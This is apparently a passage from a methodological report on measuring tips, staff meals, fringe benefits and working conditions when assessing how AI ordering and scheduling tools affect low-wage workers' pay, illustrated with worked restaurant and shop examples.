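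Average wages can also rise because low-paid workers have gone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fluctuations in Average Weekly Wages* describes the reverse case, in which a company's average wage falls when it hires janitors and food service workers, even though its total wages rise. A restaurant with six order-takers earning $600 a week and four cooks earning $900 pays an average of $720. If AI ordering replaces three of the order-takers, the average rises to $771, although nobody's pay has risen. An assessor who uses average wages should therefore also look at the number of jobs.

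### Workers missing from the figures

None of the six sources counts the income of unincorporated self-employed people as employee pay. The national accounts record it separately, as proprietors' income. Many app-based delivery drivers are independent contractors who depend on tips, so a change to an app's tipping screen could cut a driver's income by a third without affecting any figure in the tables above.

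Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a brief for Equitable Growth, notes that employers wrongly classify many employees as contractors. The best record of contractors' earnings is the tax forms that report payments to them, but researchers must wait one to two years to use those data.

OEWS, ECEC and CES leave out people who work in private households, such as nannies and live-in caregivers, and the QCEW misses some of them. The CPS reaches more of them because it interviews households, not employers. In the national accounts, the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates their cash wages mainly from the CPS. Their pay in kind includes a live-in caregiver's room, which may be the largest benefit of the job, and the Bureau describes its figure for this pay as "judgmentally derived".

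People paid off the books are the hardest to find in official statistics. If a restaurant pays a dishwasher in cash and a free dinner and leaves the job out of its reports, the QCEW will not record the job or its loss. The dishwasher might still mention the work to a CPS interviewer, so the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates income missing from tax returns using studies that match CPS answers to individual returns. These estimates improve a national total but do not identify the missing workers' restaurants or occupations. The next section covers how much tip income goes unreported by workers who are on the payroll.

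The CPS also records no earnings for unpaid family workers, though it counts them as employed if they work at least 15 hours a week. If an AI host replaced a cousin who answered the phone at a family-run restaurant in exchange for meals, the earnings data would not show the lost meals. The survey asks about earnings only in a person's main job, so its weekly earnings figure leaves out pay and tips from a bartender's second job in a hotel.

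### Putting the sources together

ECEC measures health benefits and retirement contributions, and the QCEW counts some pay in kind. Beech concluded in August 2026 that only one federal earnings source captures non-wage compensation, the CPS's Annual Social and Economic Supplement, which is a yearly set of extra questions. That conclusion is a little too sweeping, given what ECEC measures, and Beech describes the survey ECEC comes from as covering pay and benefits. ECEC reports averages for groups of jobs, so it cannot show what happened to a particular person who lost a job.

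Beech's other complaint, that the sources are hard to connect, may matter more for AI assessments. The best tool for following a person is the Census Bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics program, which uses state wage records to link workers to employers over time. It could follow the server from the restaurant to the shop, with a delay of four to six months. Because employers report those wages under state unemployment insurance laws, the server's earnings should include tips and meals in most states. The program records industry but not occupation, so it could not separate servers from cooks. Most earnings sources also lack hours, which makes it impossible to tell a lower rate of pay from a shorter week.

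Without linked data, an assessor can still combine published averages, but some combinations count the same pay twice. ECEC benefits can reasonably be added to OEWS wages, because OEWS leaves out overtime, night premiums and most bonuses, all of which ECEC counts as benefits. The assessor should multiply both by hours worked, not by 2,080, because a standard 2,080-hour year includes leave. Adding ECEC benefits to QCEW wages would count overtime, bonuses and paid leave twice. The OEWS and ECEC combination still leaves out staff meals, lodging and discounts, so the assessor has to get figures for those from the employer or the workers.

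Unstable schedules are also missing, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics records the standard schedule for each job in the survey behind ECEC and ignores short-term changes unless they become permanent. A job with 30 scheduled hours a week would be recorded the same way whether the employer kept to those hours or regularly cancelled shifts at the last minute.

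## How to count tips, meals and other pay in kind

Tips are the largest non-wage benefit for the restaurant server in the earlier example, at $12,000 a year. They are already money, so the difficulty is finding out how much workers actually receive. The server's 250 staff meals are easier to count than tips, but it is harder to put a dollar value on them.

### How much of servers' pay comes from tips

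Tax records give the best national figures on tips in the United States. *The Tipped Minimum Wage* (Talesara and Wickard, 2025) uses W-2s, the forms on which employers report each worker's yearly pay. At the average full-service restaurant in 2019, 45% of workers received tips, and tips made up half of those workers' income. At bars, 48% of workers received tips, which made up 48% of their income. At limited-service restaurants, where customers usually order at a counter, 22% of workers received tips, which made up 30% of their income. The true shares are probably higher, because workers report wages more fully than tips. The server in the example gets 40% of cash pay from tips, below the full-service average.

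The share of restaurant workers' pay that comes from tips varies widely by city. ADP Research's *The shrinking value of tips* (2024), which uses payroll records for almost 100,000 hourly workers at full-service restaurants, found that tips made up 81% of pay in Washington, D.C., 76% in Boston and 67% in New York. It also found that the share has been shrinking as base pay rises. An older analysis, the National Employment Law Project's *Wait Staff and Bartenders Depend on Tips*, put the median share at 58.5% for wait staff and 54% for bartenders.

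Much of this variation comes from the law. Under federal rules, an employer can pay a tipped worker $2.13 an hour as long as tips bring the total to at least $7.25. The $5.12 difference is called the tip credit. If tips fall short over the pay period, often a week, the employer must pay the rest. In 2019, 26 states and the District of Columbia set the tipped minimum between the federal $2.13 and their own full minimum wage, and a few other states allowed no tip credit.

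The duty to make up the difference limits what a worker can lose. Suppose a server on $2.13 an hour gets $6 in tips, and an ordering system cuts them by a quarter, to $4.50. The total is now $6.63, so the employer owes another 62 cents. The server loses 88 cents an hour instead of $1.50, if the employer obeys the law. The federal rule doesn't protect the server in the running example in this way, because the employer already pays $12.

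An assessor should not assume that every tipped worker earns as much in tips as this server. Among 2018 W-2s that reported tips, the average tip amount was about $6,000 and the median was about $2,600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taxation of Tip Income Under the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (2026). A minority of workers therefore receive most of the reported tips. The low median probably also reflects people who worked only part of the year.

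### Tips missing from the records

When the IRS, the US tax agency, planned a survey of tipping for 2016, it said tips are hard to measure because most tipping happens in private and some workers have a motive not to report what they receive. The agency planned to ask customers, who have less reason to hide a tip.

*Billions in Tip-Related Tax Noncompliance Are Not Fully Addressed* (Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, 2018) cites an earlier IRS estimate that employees failed to report $23 billion of the $44 billion they received in tips in 2006, or 52%. Doubling today's recorded tips on that basis would be a mistake, because reporting has improved. Basker, Foster and Stinson (2024), in *Tip of the Iceberg*, point to card payments, which the IRS has received separate reports on since 2011. They also describe two older incentives to report tips. Employers need reported tips to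 justify paying less than the full minimum wage, and larger restaurants face penalties if they report tips below 8% of revenue.

Census Bureau research on single-location, full-service restaurants shows how uncertain estimates of unreported tips are. A working paper, *Tip of the Iceberg* (2024), estimated that about $8 billion a year in tips was missing from tax data between 2005 and 2018. A later one, *Tip of the Iceberg* (2026), estimated more than $4 billion, assuming that customers tip 12% on average. Some workers report just enough to reach the legal minimum, but this explains only 1.5% of the missing tips. The rest are spread among workers at every level of reported tips, so correcting the figures only for workers at the minimum would recover very little.

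Estimates of unreported tips depend heavily on the assumed tip rate. If a restaurant has $1 million in sales and its staff report $80,000 in tips, then $40,000 is unreported at a tip rate of 12% and $70,000 at 15%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis uses a similar method for the national accounts, combining each industry's sales with tip rates from the IRS. Its published correction combines unreported tips with unreported wages, so an assessor cannot get a figure for tips alone from it.

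Surveys of workers can also miss tips. Basker and colleagues matched restaurant workers' W-2s to their answers in a Census Bureau household survey. They found that 18% had tips on their W-2 but reported none in the survey, 17% had tips in both, and 5% had them only in the survey. About half of the workers with tips on their W-2s therefore left them out of their survey answers. A question that names tips and asks about a recent week might do better than a general question about income, though these figures don't test that.

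A restaurant's card records are more reliable but miss cash. They may also credit the whole tip to the server who closed the check, even if that server shares it with the bartender and the person who clears the tables. A new ordering system can change both tips and the share of them that the records capture. Suppose the server in the example gets $9,000 of the $12,000 in tips by card and the rest in cash. The restaurant then installs tablets, every customer pays by card, and tips total $9,000. The server has lost $3,000, but recorded tips are unchanged.

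To avoid this error, the assessor needs an estimate of cash tips before the change. A crude method is to assume that cash customers tip at the same rate as card customers. If three-quarters of the server's sales were on cards, a server who received $9,000 in card tips would have received $12,000 in total.

### How the 2025 tax deduction may change the record

In 2025 Congress let households deduct up to $25,000 a year in tips from their taxable income for tax years 2025 to 2028. The deduction applies only to reported tips, and workers still owe their share of Social Security and Medicare taxes on them. For a worker who pays income tax at 10%, reporting another $1,000 in cash tips used to cost $176.50 in federal tax. It now costs $76.50, all of it for Social Security and Medicare.

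Many tipped workers have even less reason to change what they report. About 37% of tipped workers earned too little in 2022 to owe income tax, before counting credits, so a deduction gives them little or nothing. Reported tips also still count toward adjusted gross income, which helps determine eligibility for some federal benefits, so a low-paid server could lose benefits by reporting more.

The reporting rules may matter more than the incentive. For pay earned from 2026, employers must add a code for the worker's tipped occupation and the amount of qualified tips to the W-2, according to the accounting firm RSM. Final rules from the IRS (2026) list more than 70 occupations, from bartenders to water taxi operators. The federal program that links workers to employers over time does not record occupation, so the W-2 data could become the first large tax record that separates a server's tips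 from a bartender's. Researchers would have to match the codes, which are Treasury's own, to the occupations that exposure scores use. Self-employed workers can also claim the deduction if their tips appear on the right tax forms. That could improve data on delivery drivers, whom most pay statistics leave out.

Even so, these data will begin in 2026 and cannot show what happened to tips when restaurants adopted AI ordering earlier. The deduction also ends after 2028 unless Congress extends it. If workers report more of their tips while it lasts, the increase could hide a fall in actual tips, and reported tips could drop in 2029 for reasons unrelated to AI.

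The first claims for the tip deduction numbered more than 7.5 million and averaged over $7,000, for a total of more than $52 billion, according to the Senate Finance Committee. W-2s recorded about $38 billion in tips in 2018. It is unclear whether tip reporting has improved, because rising prices and claims by self-employed workers could explain much of the difference.

Compulsory service charges create another gap, because the deduction excludes any charge that customers cannot refuse or change, even if the restaurant passes it on to staff. If a restaurant replaces tips with such a charge when it installs AI ordering, its servers' qualified tips fall to zero regardless of how much income they lose. The assessor has to find out how much of the charge reaches them.

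### What ordering technology does to tips

The evidence here is thin. The largest study of the technology itself, *At Your Service on the Table* (Tan and Netessine, 2017), covers more than 2.6 million transactions at 66 restaurants of a casual dining chain. The chain installed tablets on its tables at different times in different restaurants, which allowed a comparison between restaurants that had the tablets and those that did not yet have them. Sales per check rose by about 2.9%, meals became 9.7% shorter, and the number of waiters did not change significantly.

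Those results measure sales and time but not tips. If customers kept tipping 18%, tips per check would rise by 2.9% along with sales. If the rate fell to about 17.5%, the gain would disappear, and any further fall would leave the server with less. Shorter meals could help on a busy night, when a server can take another table, but not on a quiet one. Waiters at this chain still took the food order and the first alcoholic drink order. A system that took over those orders too would remove more of the contact that customers tip for.

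Other research measures tipping more directly, but mostly in settings unlike an AI-equipped restaurant. *Service Robots* (2020) compared humanoid robots with human staff in five studies and found that customers tipped less when a robot served them. In restaurants with tabletop tablets, people still serve the food. *An Examination of Customers’ Attitudes About Tabletop Technology in Full-Service Restaurants* found that tip percentages were higher among customers who said the device improved their visit, but these customers may have liked the device and tipped well because they enjoyed the meal.

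Experiments on payment screens also provide little evidence of a large effect in either direction. Goh et al. (2022) simulated a coffee shop on a computer and found that people did not tip more when they paid on a screen than when they paid in other ways, or when they could see a server. *Tipping Dilemma in Restaurants’ Age of Automation* reports two experiments with US consumers, in which people who felt more obliged to tip found an explicit request for a tip more unfair.

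A survey in Restaurant Business' *Check of consumer perceptions yields some touch-screen surprises* allows a rough estimate of the effect. Most respondents intended to tip the same on a device as before, but 12% said they tipped less. If those customers had average bills and halved their tips, total tips would fall by 6% and the server would lose $720 a year, compared with $3,000 in version A of the example. Version A, in which tips fall by a quarter (for example, from 20% of the bill to 15%), is therefore a severe case for the assessor to test, not a forecast.

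How a restaurant sets up the system can also affect tips. Talesara and Wickard found that when a state raised the tipped minimum wage by 10%, tips fell by 4%, mostly because customers tipped a smaller percentage of the bill. They suggest that restaurants added service fees, lowered their recommended tips or sold more takeout. An ordering screen makes the recommended tip easy to change. If tips fall after a restaurant introduces AI ordering, an assessor should check whether the restaurant also changed the recommended tips, since it could reverse that change without removing the AI.

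### Three prices for a staff meal

An assessor can price a benefit in kind at what it costs the employer, at what it would cost in a shop, or at what the worker would pay for it. Suppose the ingredients of the server's staff meal cost the restaurant $3 and a similar meal nearby costs $6. Over 250 shifts, the meals come to $750 at the employer's cost and $1,500 at the shop price. Neither calculation depends on who eats the meal. What the worker would pay does, as three servers who get the same meal show:

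| What the server would do without the staff meal | Employer's cost | Shop price | What the server would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the $6 meal nearby | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| Bring a $2 sandwich from home | $3 | $6 | $4 |
| Eat nothing, and leave the staff meal untouched | $3 | $6 | $0 |

Only a server who would have bought the meal saves the full $6 shop price. The server who would have eaten a $2 sandwich saves $2 and values having a hot dinner with nothing to prepare at another $2. A worker who chooses to eat the staff meal usually values it at no less than the spending it replaces and no more than the shop price, though the value can be higher if nothing is open nearby or the break is too short to go out. The shop price therefore usually overstates the loss for workers who would not have bought the meal, and an assessor who has only that price should treat it as an upper limit in most cases.

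Employer cost measures what the restaurant saves by ending staff meals, not what workers lose. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal wage law in the US, employers can count the reasonable cost of meals toward the minimum wage, but can't include a profit. An employer who counts a $3 meal in a six-hour shift can pay 50 cents an hour less in cash. A server who doesn't eat the meal still loses the $3. When counting a meal as a benefit, the assessor should therefore subtract any amount the employer has taken out of the worker's pay for it.

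The amount a worker would pay for a meal is the most relevant price for measuring a loss, but also the hardest to obtain. People often struggle to answer hypothetical questions about small sums, and someone short of cash may offer little for a meal they badly need. It is usually easier to ask what the worker ate on their last day off, or how they got meals before the job provided them. The answers can be used to estimate the spending that the meal replaces, which is a lower limit on its value to the worker.

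### Unsold food, discounts, rooms and childcare

The same three prices apply to other pay in kind, though the gaps between them can be much larger. An assessor usually has to collect the quantities from workers, since the main occupational wage survey leaves out discounts and perquisites. The amounts in the examples below are hypothetical.

A bakery worker takes home three unsold loaves twice a week, for 50 weeks. At the shop price of $4 each, the bread is worth $1,200 a year. It costs the bakery nothing extra if the loaves would otherwise be thrown away. If the worker would otherwise buy one $2 supermarket loaf each time, the bread replaces $200 of spending. The extra loaves add some value if there are children or neighbors to eat them, but each one is probably worth less than the one before. AI could reduce this benefit without changing the worker's job or wage. A bakery that uses it to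 forecast demand more accurately would have less bread left at closing time, and would count the reduction in waste as a saving.

Staff discounts are easy to overvalue because they encourage people to buy more. Suppose a shop worker with a 20% discount buys goods with a list price of $1,000 a year but would buy $600 worth without it. The discount is worth at least $120, the saving on what the worker would have bought anyway, and at most $200. The midpoint, $160, is a reasonable estimate. If another shop sells the same goods for 10% less than the list price, the saving is about half as large.

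Lodging is often the largest in-kind benefit for live-in domestic workers. If a similar room rents for $900 a month but the worker would otherwise share an apartment for $600, the room replaces $600 of spending. Its value above $600 depends on how much the worker prefers it to sharing. It may be worth less than a rented room if the employer expects help during the night. A worker who loses the job also has to move at once and perhaps pay a deposit, and neither the employer's accounts nor the monthly rent would include those costs.

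Free childcare at work can be worth almost nothing or more than its market price. A server whose child does homework in the restaurant's back office for an hour on each of 250 shifts gets care that would cost $3,000 a year at $12 an hour. If a grandmother would gladly look after the child, the server loses little when the arrangement ends. If nobody else can, and no childcare provider offers one-hour evening care, the server may have to give up the shift. The loss is then the shift's pay, minus whatever the server could earn or save by being at home. The assessor should count either the childcare or the lost pay, because counting both would count the same loss twice.

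### The server's tips and meals

The table gives a full year's tips and meals in the original job, the job with AI ordering (version A) and the later shop job (version B).

| | Before | Version A: AI ordering | Version B: shop job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | $12,000 | $9,000 | none |
| Staff meals at the shop price, $6 | $1,500 | $1,500 | none |
| Staff meals at the employer's cost, $3 | $750 | $750 | none |

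If customers in version A tip less for the same food, they keep the $3,000 a year that the server loses. An assessment covering everyone should record both the server's loss and the customers' gain.

In version B, the server also lost 125 meals, worth $750 at the shop price, during the six months without work. The $15,000 of lost wages and tips already includes the $6,000 in tips, so the assessor should not add the tips again.

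Taxes change these amounts slightly. If the server has no other income and all the tips qualify for the deduction, losing $3,000 in tips reduces take-home pay by about $2,770 while the deduction lasts, roughly $300 more than without it. Moving to the shop job cuts the server's cash pay by $4,500 a year before tax but about $4,900 after federal tax, because the shop wage is fully taxable. Meals can also be worth more than their price if they are untaxed. A server who pays income tax at 10% would need about $1,820 in extra wages to buy $1,500 worth of food.

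### Are tips worth keeping?

Critics of tipping cited by Talesara and Wickard argue that it exposes workers to harassment and wage theft and makes their earnings less predictable. The Economic Policy Institute describes the tip credit, which Congress introduced in 1966, as the part of the minimum wage that customers pay. On this view, tips subsidize low-wage employers, and staff meals and discounts can do the same.

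These are reasons to replace tips with wages. If the restaurant had ended tipping and raised the server's wage by $8 an hour, the server would have lost no money before tax and gained a steadier income. In version A, the server loses $2 an hour in tips and gets no raise, which leaves $3,000 less to live on whether or not tipping is fair.

An assessor should check total pay before concluding that a higher base wage has made up for lost tips. In the states that Talesara and Wickard studied, higher tipped minimum wages raised base pay, but tips fell enough that reported earnings did not rise. If workers underreport tips, their true earnings fell. Earlier studies generally found that earnings rose, so the question is still open.

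Two of the criticisms affect the size of the loss. First, tips vary from week to week, and a worker who would rather have a guaranteed $7 an hour than tips averaging $8 loses the equivalent of less than $8 an hour if the tips disappear. Second, if tips subsidize the employer, a restaurant may eventually have to raise wages to keep its staff when tips fall. The assessor can subtract that raise from the loss once it happens, but until then the worker bears the full loss.

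## How to value insurance, leave, schedules and treatment at work

Tips are money, and a staff meal can be valued at the price of a similar meal in a nearby shop. Insurance and paid leave have a cost to the employer, which official statistics record. A predictable schedule or a respectful manager usually has no market price or recorded cost, so economists value such conditions by estimating how much pay people would give up for them.

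### Who has fringe benefits

Low-paid and high-paid workers differ much more in fringe benefits than in wages. The table shows what private employers spent per hour worked in March 2026, the latest month for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives figures by wage level.

| Employer's cost per hour worked | 10th wage percentile | Median | 90th wage percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | $14.88 | $24.15 | $60.39 |
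| Paid leave | $0.48 | $2.24 | $8.04 |
| Insurance | $0.72 | $3.51 | $6.77 |
| Retirement and savings | $0.10 | $0.82 | $4.20 |
| Leave, insurance and retirement as a share of wages | 9% | 27% | 31% |

The wage at the 90th percentile is four times the wage at the 10th, but employers spend almost 15 times as much on leave, insurance and retirement at the 90th percentile as at the 10th. The published total for all benefits at the 10th percentile is $3.18 an hour, but about half of that is Social Security contributions and other payments that the law requires.

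*Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025), a review of research on what jobs offer besides pay, reports that in 2014 benefits made up over twice as large a share of pay at the 80th percentile as at the 20th. The comparison draws on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compensation inequality* (2015), which also found that wages were about 5 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th, while total compensation was 6.1 times as high.

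Average costs don't show how few low-paid workers have some of these benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Benefits in the United States* (2026) reports how many workers have them. It groups workers by the average wage of their occupation, so a well-paid person in a low-paid occupation is still counted in the lowest wage quarter.

| Private-industry workers, March 2026 | Lowest-paid quarter of occupations | Highest-paid quarter |
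|---|---|---|
| Could join an employer's medical plan | 39% | 94% |
| Enrolled in one | 19% | 68% |
| Could join a retirement plan | 48% | 92% |
| Took part in one | 22% | 81% |
| Had paid sick leave | 61% | 95% |
| Had paid vacation | 55% | 94% |

Workers whose hours are cut can lose benefits even if their hourly wage stays the same. In private industry, 87% of full-time workers could join a medical plan, compared with 23% of part-time workers. In June 2026 employers spent $17.03 an hour on benefits for full-time staff and $5.05 for part-time staff, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If scheduling software cuts a cook's week from 40 hours to 25, the cook could lose the health plan as well as 15 hours' pay.

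### Insurance and paid leave

An assessor valuing insurance should count the workers enrolled in a plan, not everyone eligible for one. Private employers spend an average of $1.36 an hour on insurance across all service workers, 23% of whom are in a medical plan. For those enrolled, the cost could be as much as $5.90 an hour, but it is probably somewhat less because they tend to work longer hours and some of the money buys life and disability insurance.

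The amount a worker pays toward an employer's health plan is a lower limit on what the plan is worth to them. Enrolled workers in the lowest-paid quarter pay an average of 24% of the premium for single coverage. If the premium is $600 a month, the worker pays $144 and the employer pays $456, so the plan is worth at least $144 a month to a worker who enrolls. A worker who loses the job and buys the same plan alone loses the employer's $456 a month. The loss is much smaller if the worker can move to Medicaid instead.

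About half the workers in the lowest-paid quarter who could join a medical plan do not. Some have cheaper coverage elsewhere, while others may need insurance but be unable to afford the $144. A worker who turns down the plan is therefore unwilling or unable to pay that much for it, but may still need it.

Economic theory gives a rough guide to how the employer's cost compares with the worker's value. In the simplest model that Mas describes, an employer adds to a benefit until

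value of the last unit to the worker = (1 − t) × its cost to the employer

where t is the tax rate on wages. With a tax rate of 20%, the last dollar of insurance is worth 80 cents to the worker, the same as a dollar of wages after tax. At 40% it is worth 60 cents, which helps explain why high earners get more of their pay in untaxed benefits. Earlier dollars of insurance are worth more than the last one, so the whole plan can still be worth more than it costs. The model assumes that employers compete freely for workers and know what they want. Mas doubts that real labor markets are that competitive, so an assessor should treat the employer's cost as a starting point and adjust it for the worker's alternatives.

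Access to paid sick leave depends heavily on where a worker lives. Federal law generally doesn't require private employers to provide it, but the Congressional Research Service's *Paid Sick Leave in the United States* (2026) counts 18 states, including the District of Columbia, that do. In the Pacific states, 97% of private-industry workers have paid sick leave, compared with 59% in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee. Where state law requires it, workers who lose a job can expect sick leave in the next one, so they mostly lose any unused days and cover between jobs.

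### Choice experiments

A schedule has no premium or employer contribution from which to estimate its value, so economists ask people to choose between two jobs that differ in pay and one other feature. They vary the difference in pay at random. In an invented example, 500 applicants choose between two call-center jobs. One pays $20 an hour, and the manager sets the shifts. The other pays less but lets workers set their own hours. The researchers randomly split the applicants into five groups of 100 and offer each group a different wage for the second job.

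| Pay cut for setting one's own hours | None | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants out of 100 who accept it | 84 | 69 | 50 | 31 | 16 |

An applicant who accepts a pay cut to set their own hours values that choice more than the lost money. Half the applicants accept a cut of $2 an hour, or 10% of the wage, so they value setting their own hours at more than that. Even when the two jobs pay the same, 16 applicants prefer the one where the manager sets the schedule.

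To use all the answers at once, researchers can fit a curve to them. A common choice is

share who accept = Φ(c + b × pay cut)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. In this example c is 1 and b is −0.5. The average willingness to pay is −c/b, or $2, and its standard deviation is −1/b, also $2. With a spread that wide, the average is a poor guide to any one worker.

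Surveys often vary several job features at once. Researchers then estimate how much weight people give to each feature and to the logarithm of the wage when they choose, and divide the feature's weight by the wage's. If a quiet workplace has a weight of 0.4 and the log wage has a weight of 4, quiet is worth about 10% of pay.

People may not choose in life as they do in a survey. Studies that asked people to value the natural environment have produced inconsistent answers. Mas argues that work is different, because people make similar choices throughout their careers and have clear preferences about them. He and Amanda Pallais tested this by comparing real job applicants with survey respondents. The applicants would give up 7.8% of pay for the option to work from home, and the respondents 8.4%. In another experiment, people valued an hour off work at 60% of the wage in real applications and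 61% in the survey.

### What workers would pay for leave, schedules and respect

The work-from-home figure comes from an experiment that Mas and Pallais ran during a real hiring process for a call center and published in 2017. Applicants chose between a standard nine-to-five, Monday-to-Friday office job and an alternative, with randomly chosen wages. On average they would give up none of their wage to set their own schedule, but 20% of it to avoid a schedule set by the employer and 19% to avoid weekend work. Workers who most disliked employer-set schedules were no less likely to have them, so an assessor cannot assume that people with such schedules don't mind them.

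Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, used answers from 1,815 workers aged 25 to 71, drawn from a nationally representative panel. The workers chose between hypothetical jobs that varied in pay, hours and nine other features. They valued moving from a job with none of the good features to one with the best version of every feature the same as a 56% raise. In the version published in 2023, ten days of paid leave was worth a 16.4% raise and setting one's own schedule was worth 8.9%.

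The 8.9% seems to conflict with the zero that Mas and Pallais found, but people applying to one call center are not typical of all workers. Those applicants were also comparing a schedule they set themselves with fixed weekday hours, which suit many people, whereas workers in a national survey may have had a less convenient alternative in mind. The value of a say over hours therefore depends largely on the schedule a worker would have without it.

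Respondents valued paid leave at 16.4% of pay, which is surprisingly high because ten days are only about 4% of a working year. Suppose a shop worker earns $17 an hour for 1,500 hours a year, or $25,500, in six-hour shifts. Ten days of paid leave cost the employer $1,020, but 16.4% of the worker's pay is $4,182. If the worker could take the same ten days off unpaid, losing paid leave would cost at most $1,020 in missed pay. Respondents may have given a higher value because they imagined a job in which they could not take time off at all, or in which being ill put the job at risk. They may also have exaggerated somewhat because the choices were hypothetical. An assessor should use about $1,020 when unpaid time off is available and consider a higher figure when each absence counts against the worker.

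Choice experiments can also put a value on how supervisors treat workers. Mas cites Dube and colleagues' Walmart study and other studies of hostile workplaces as evidence that treatment strongly affects which jobs people choose. Treatment differs between managers in the same company, so an assessor needs to ask staff about the workplace being assessed rather than rely on an industry average.

### Why wages are a poor guide to the value of conditions

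An older approach is to infer the value of a working condition from its compensating differential, the difference in pay that offsets it. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that harder or dirtier work has to pay more, and by the same reasoning a job with better conditions can pay less.

Even when the theory holds, the differential reflects only the workers at the margin. Suppose 100 cleaners all prefer to work days. Ten would work nights for an extra $1 an hour, another ten for $2, and so on up to $10. Employers who need 30 night cleaners must pay an extra $3. The average cleaner would want $5.50, so the differential understates how much most of them dislike nights. The ten who would accept $1 receive $2 more than they need, which is a job rent.

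If employers bring in cleaning robots and need only ten people at night, the pay differential for night work falls to $1, even though workers dislike nights as much as before. An assessor who used the new figure would undervalue the remaining night work.

In practice, researchers often find no differential, or one with the wrong sign. An experiment by Mas and Pallais found that people would accept 8% less pay to work from home. Yet according to Mas, jobs that allow it pay about 10% more than others, even after adjusting for education, occupation and industry, as if people needed extra pay to do so.

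Mas attributes the contradiction to differences between employers. More productive firms tend to hire more skilled people, share more of their profits with staff and offer more working from home. He estimates that pay rises by about 0.96% for each 1% increase in a firm's productivity. To explain the 18-percentage-point gap between the two results, firms that offer working from home would therefore have to be at least 21% more productive than others (0.18 / 0.96 ≈ 0.19 on a logarithmic scale).

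Studies of dangerous work show how much the estimated value of a working condition can depend on the method. Mas describes research by Lavetti and Schmutte that used employment records and an unusually complete count of deaths at work. Without adjustments, one extra death a year per 1,000 workers went with wages about 16% lower, which would mean that workers accept less pay for more danger. Wages were about 32% higher after adjusting for education, occupation, industry and other characteristics, but only 4% higher after adjusting for differences between individual workers. The researchers' preferred estimate, which also adjusted for differences between employers, was about 19% higher. Following the same workers from job to job did not remove the bias, probably because people who move to better jobs often gain pay and safety together.

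Employers can also respond to a change in one working condition by changing something other than the wage. Lee and Taylor found that when government inspections led to safer workplaces, as much as 40% of the compensating differential came through lower fringe benefits instead of lower wages. Comparing wages alone would have missed that part.

### Estimating the price of good conditions

Bell (2023), in *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality*, proposes a way to avoid some of these problems using ordinary survey data. A standard regression compares people with the same education and assumes that they could all have had the same jobs. Bell instead treats education as a rough sign of how good a worker's options are. He assumes that education affects the overall quality of the jobs people can get, but not how they trade off pay against conditions among jobs of the same overall quality.

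Suppose people who earn $20 an hour with regular schedules have the same average education as people who earn $22 with irregular ones. On Bell's assumption, the two jobs are equally good overall, so workers give up $2 an hour for a regular schedule. A standard regression might instead show that regular schedules go with higher pay, because people with better options tend to get both.

Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* reports that safer jobs appear to pay more in simple comparisons, but the new method shows that workers give up pay for safety, autonomy, regular schedules and work in nonprofit organizations. It attributes up to two-thirds of the gender pay gap to pay given up for better conditions, in part because women are more likely to hold jobs with regular schedules. It finds little such effect for racial pay gaps, which have more to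 do with who can get the better-paid jobs.

The result depends on the assumption about education. If educated people care more about regular schedules than others do, even when choosing between equally good jobs, they will be overrepresented in jobs with regular schedules, and the method will overestimate the price of a regular schedule.

Bell's method also estimates what workers have to give up for a condition, not what it is worth to them. In an example from Equitable Growth, men prefer coffee in the break room and women prefer tea. If both cost the employer the same, neither group has to accept lower pay to get its preferred drink, however strong its preference. The amount a worker would pay to keep a condition is usually more relevant to an AI impact assessment than the condition's price in the labor market.

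### Good pay and good conditions usually go together

Although there is a trade-off between pay and conditions, low-paid jobs do not necessarily make up for their wages in other ways. Mas reports that every study he knows of finds better conditions at firms that pay more. He also cites research on German firms by Caldwell, Haegele and Heining that finds better pay in jobs with better conditions. He notes that in the data from Maestas and colleagues, college graduates earned about 68% more than other workers. Adding the value of working conditions, not including insurance or pensions, raised the gap to about 99%.

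These findings are compatible with Bell's. A worker choosing between two equally good jobs may have to accept less pay for a better schedule, while someone with better options can get more of both. Job moves include both situations. In US records that follow workers between employers, 40% of people who move directly between jobs go to a firm that pays less, which suggests that many move for reasons other than pay.

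An assessor should therefore treat a worker who chose a lower-paid job differently from one who lost a job to AI and took what was available. The worker who chose to move probably got better conditions that make up for the lower pay. A displaced worker whose pay falls probably has worse conditions as well, so the fall in pay is likely to understate the total loss.

### AI that manages work

An assessor can use these estimates to value what workers lose when AI takes over scheduling. Suppose a shop moves the worker on $25,500 a year from fixed weekday hours to shifts that software sets using forecasts of customer numbers. If the worker dislikes this as much as the average applicant in Mas and Pallais's experiment disliked employer-set schedules, the loss equals 20% of pay, or $5,100 a year, even though the wage stays the same.

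The same software would do much less harm in a workplace where managers already changed shifts at short notice, as many did in Los Angeles fast food. A system that published shifts two weeks ahead and kept to them would be a gain for workers. To tell these cases apart, an assessor needs records from before and after the system arrived that show how much notice workers got, how often shifts changed late, how many shifts fell on evenings and weekends, and how much weekly hours varied.

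A scheduling system usually affects everyone on the rota, so an assessor should add up the losses across the staff. Suppose a system saves a restaurant $10,000 a year, and each of its 20 workers would give up $600 a year to keep the old schedule. The staff lose $12,000 in total, which is more than the restaurant saves. If the workers could easily find equally good jobs elsewhere, the restaurant would eventually have to raise wages or change the schedule to keep them. Otherwise, it would have little reason to do either.

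None of the estimates described here gives a monetary value for AI monitoring. An assessor could estimate one with a choice experiment that offers workers two versions of their job at different wages, one with a headset that checks whether they say "thank you" and one without. Workers who had used such a headset for a few months would give more reliable answers, because Mas's case for trusting these surveys is that people know what they want from familiar features of work.

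Workers also need to trust whoever runs the survey. Companies already use choice surveys to design benefit packages, and Mas says they could use the answers to offer staff no more than necessary. Workers who suspect this have a reason to hide what they value. An independent researcher or a union could collect the answers and give the employer only the totals.

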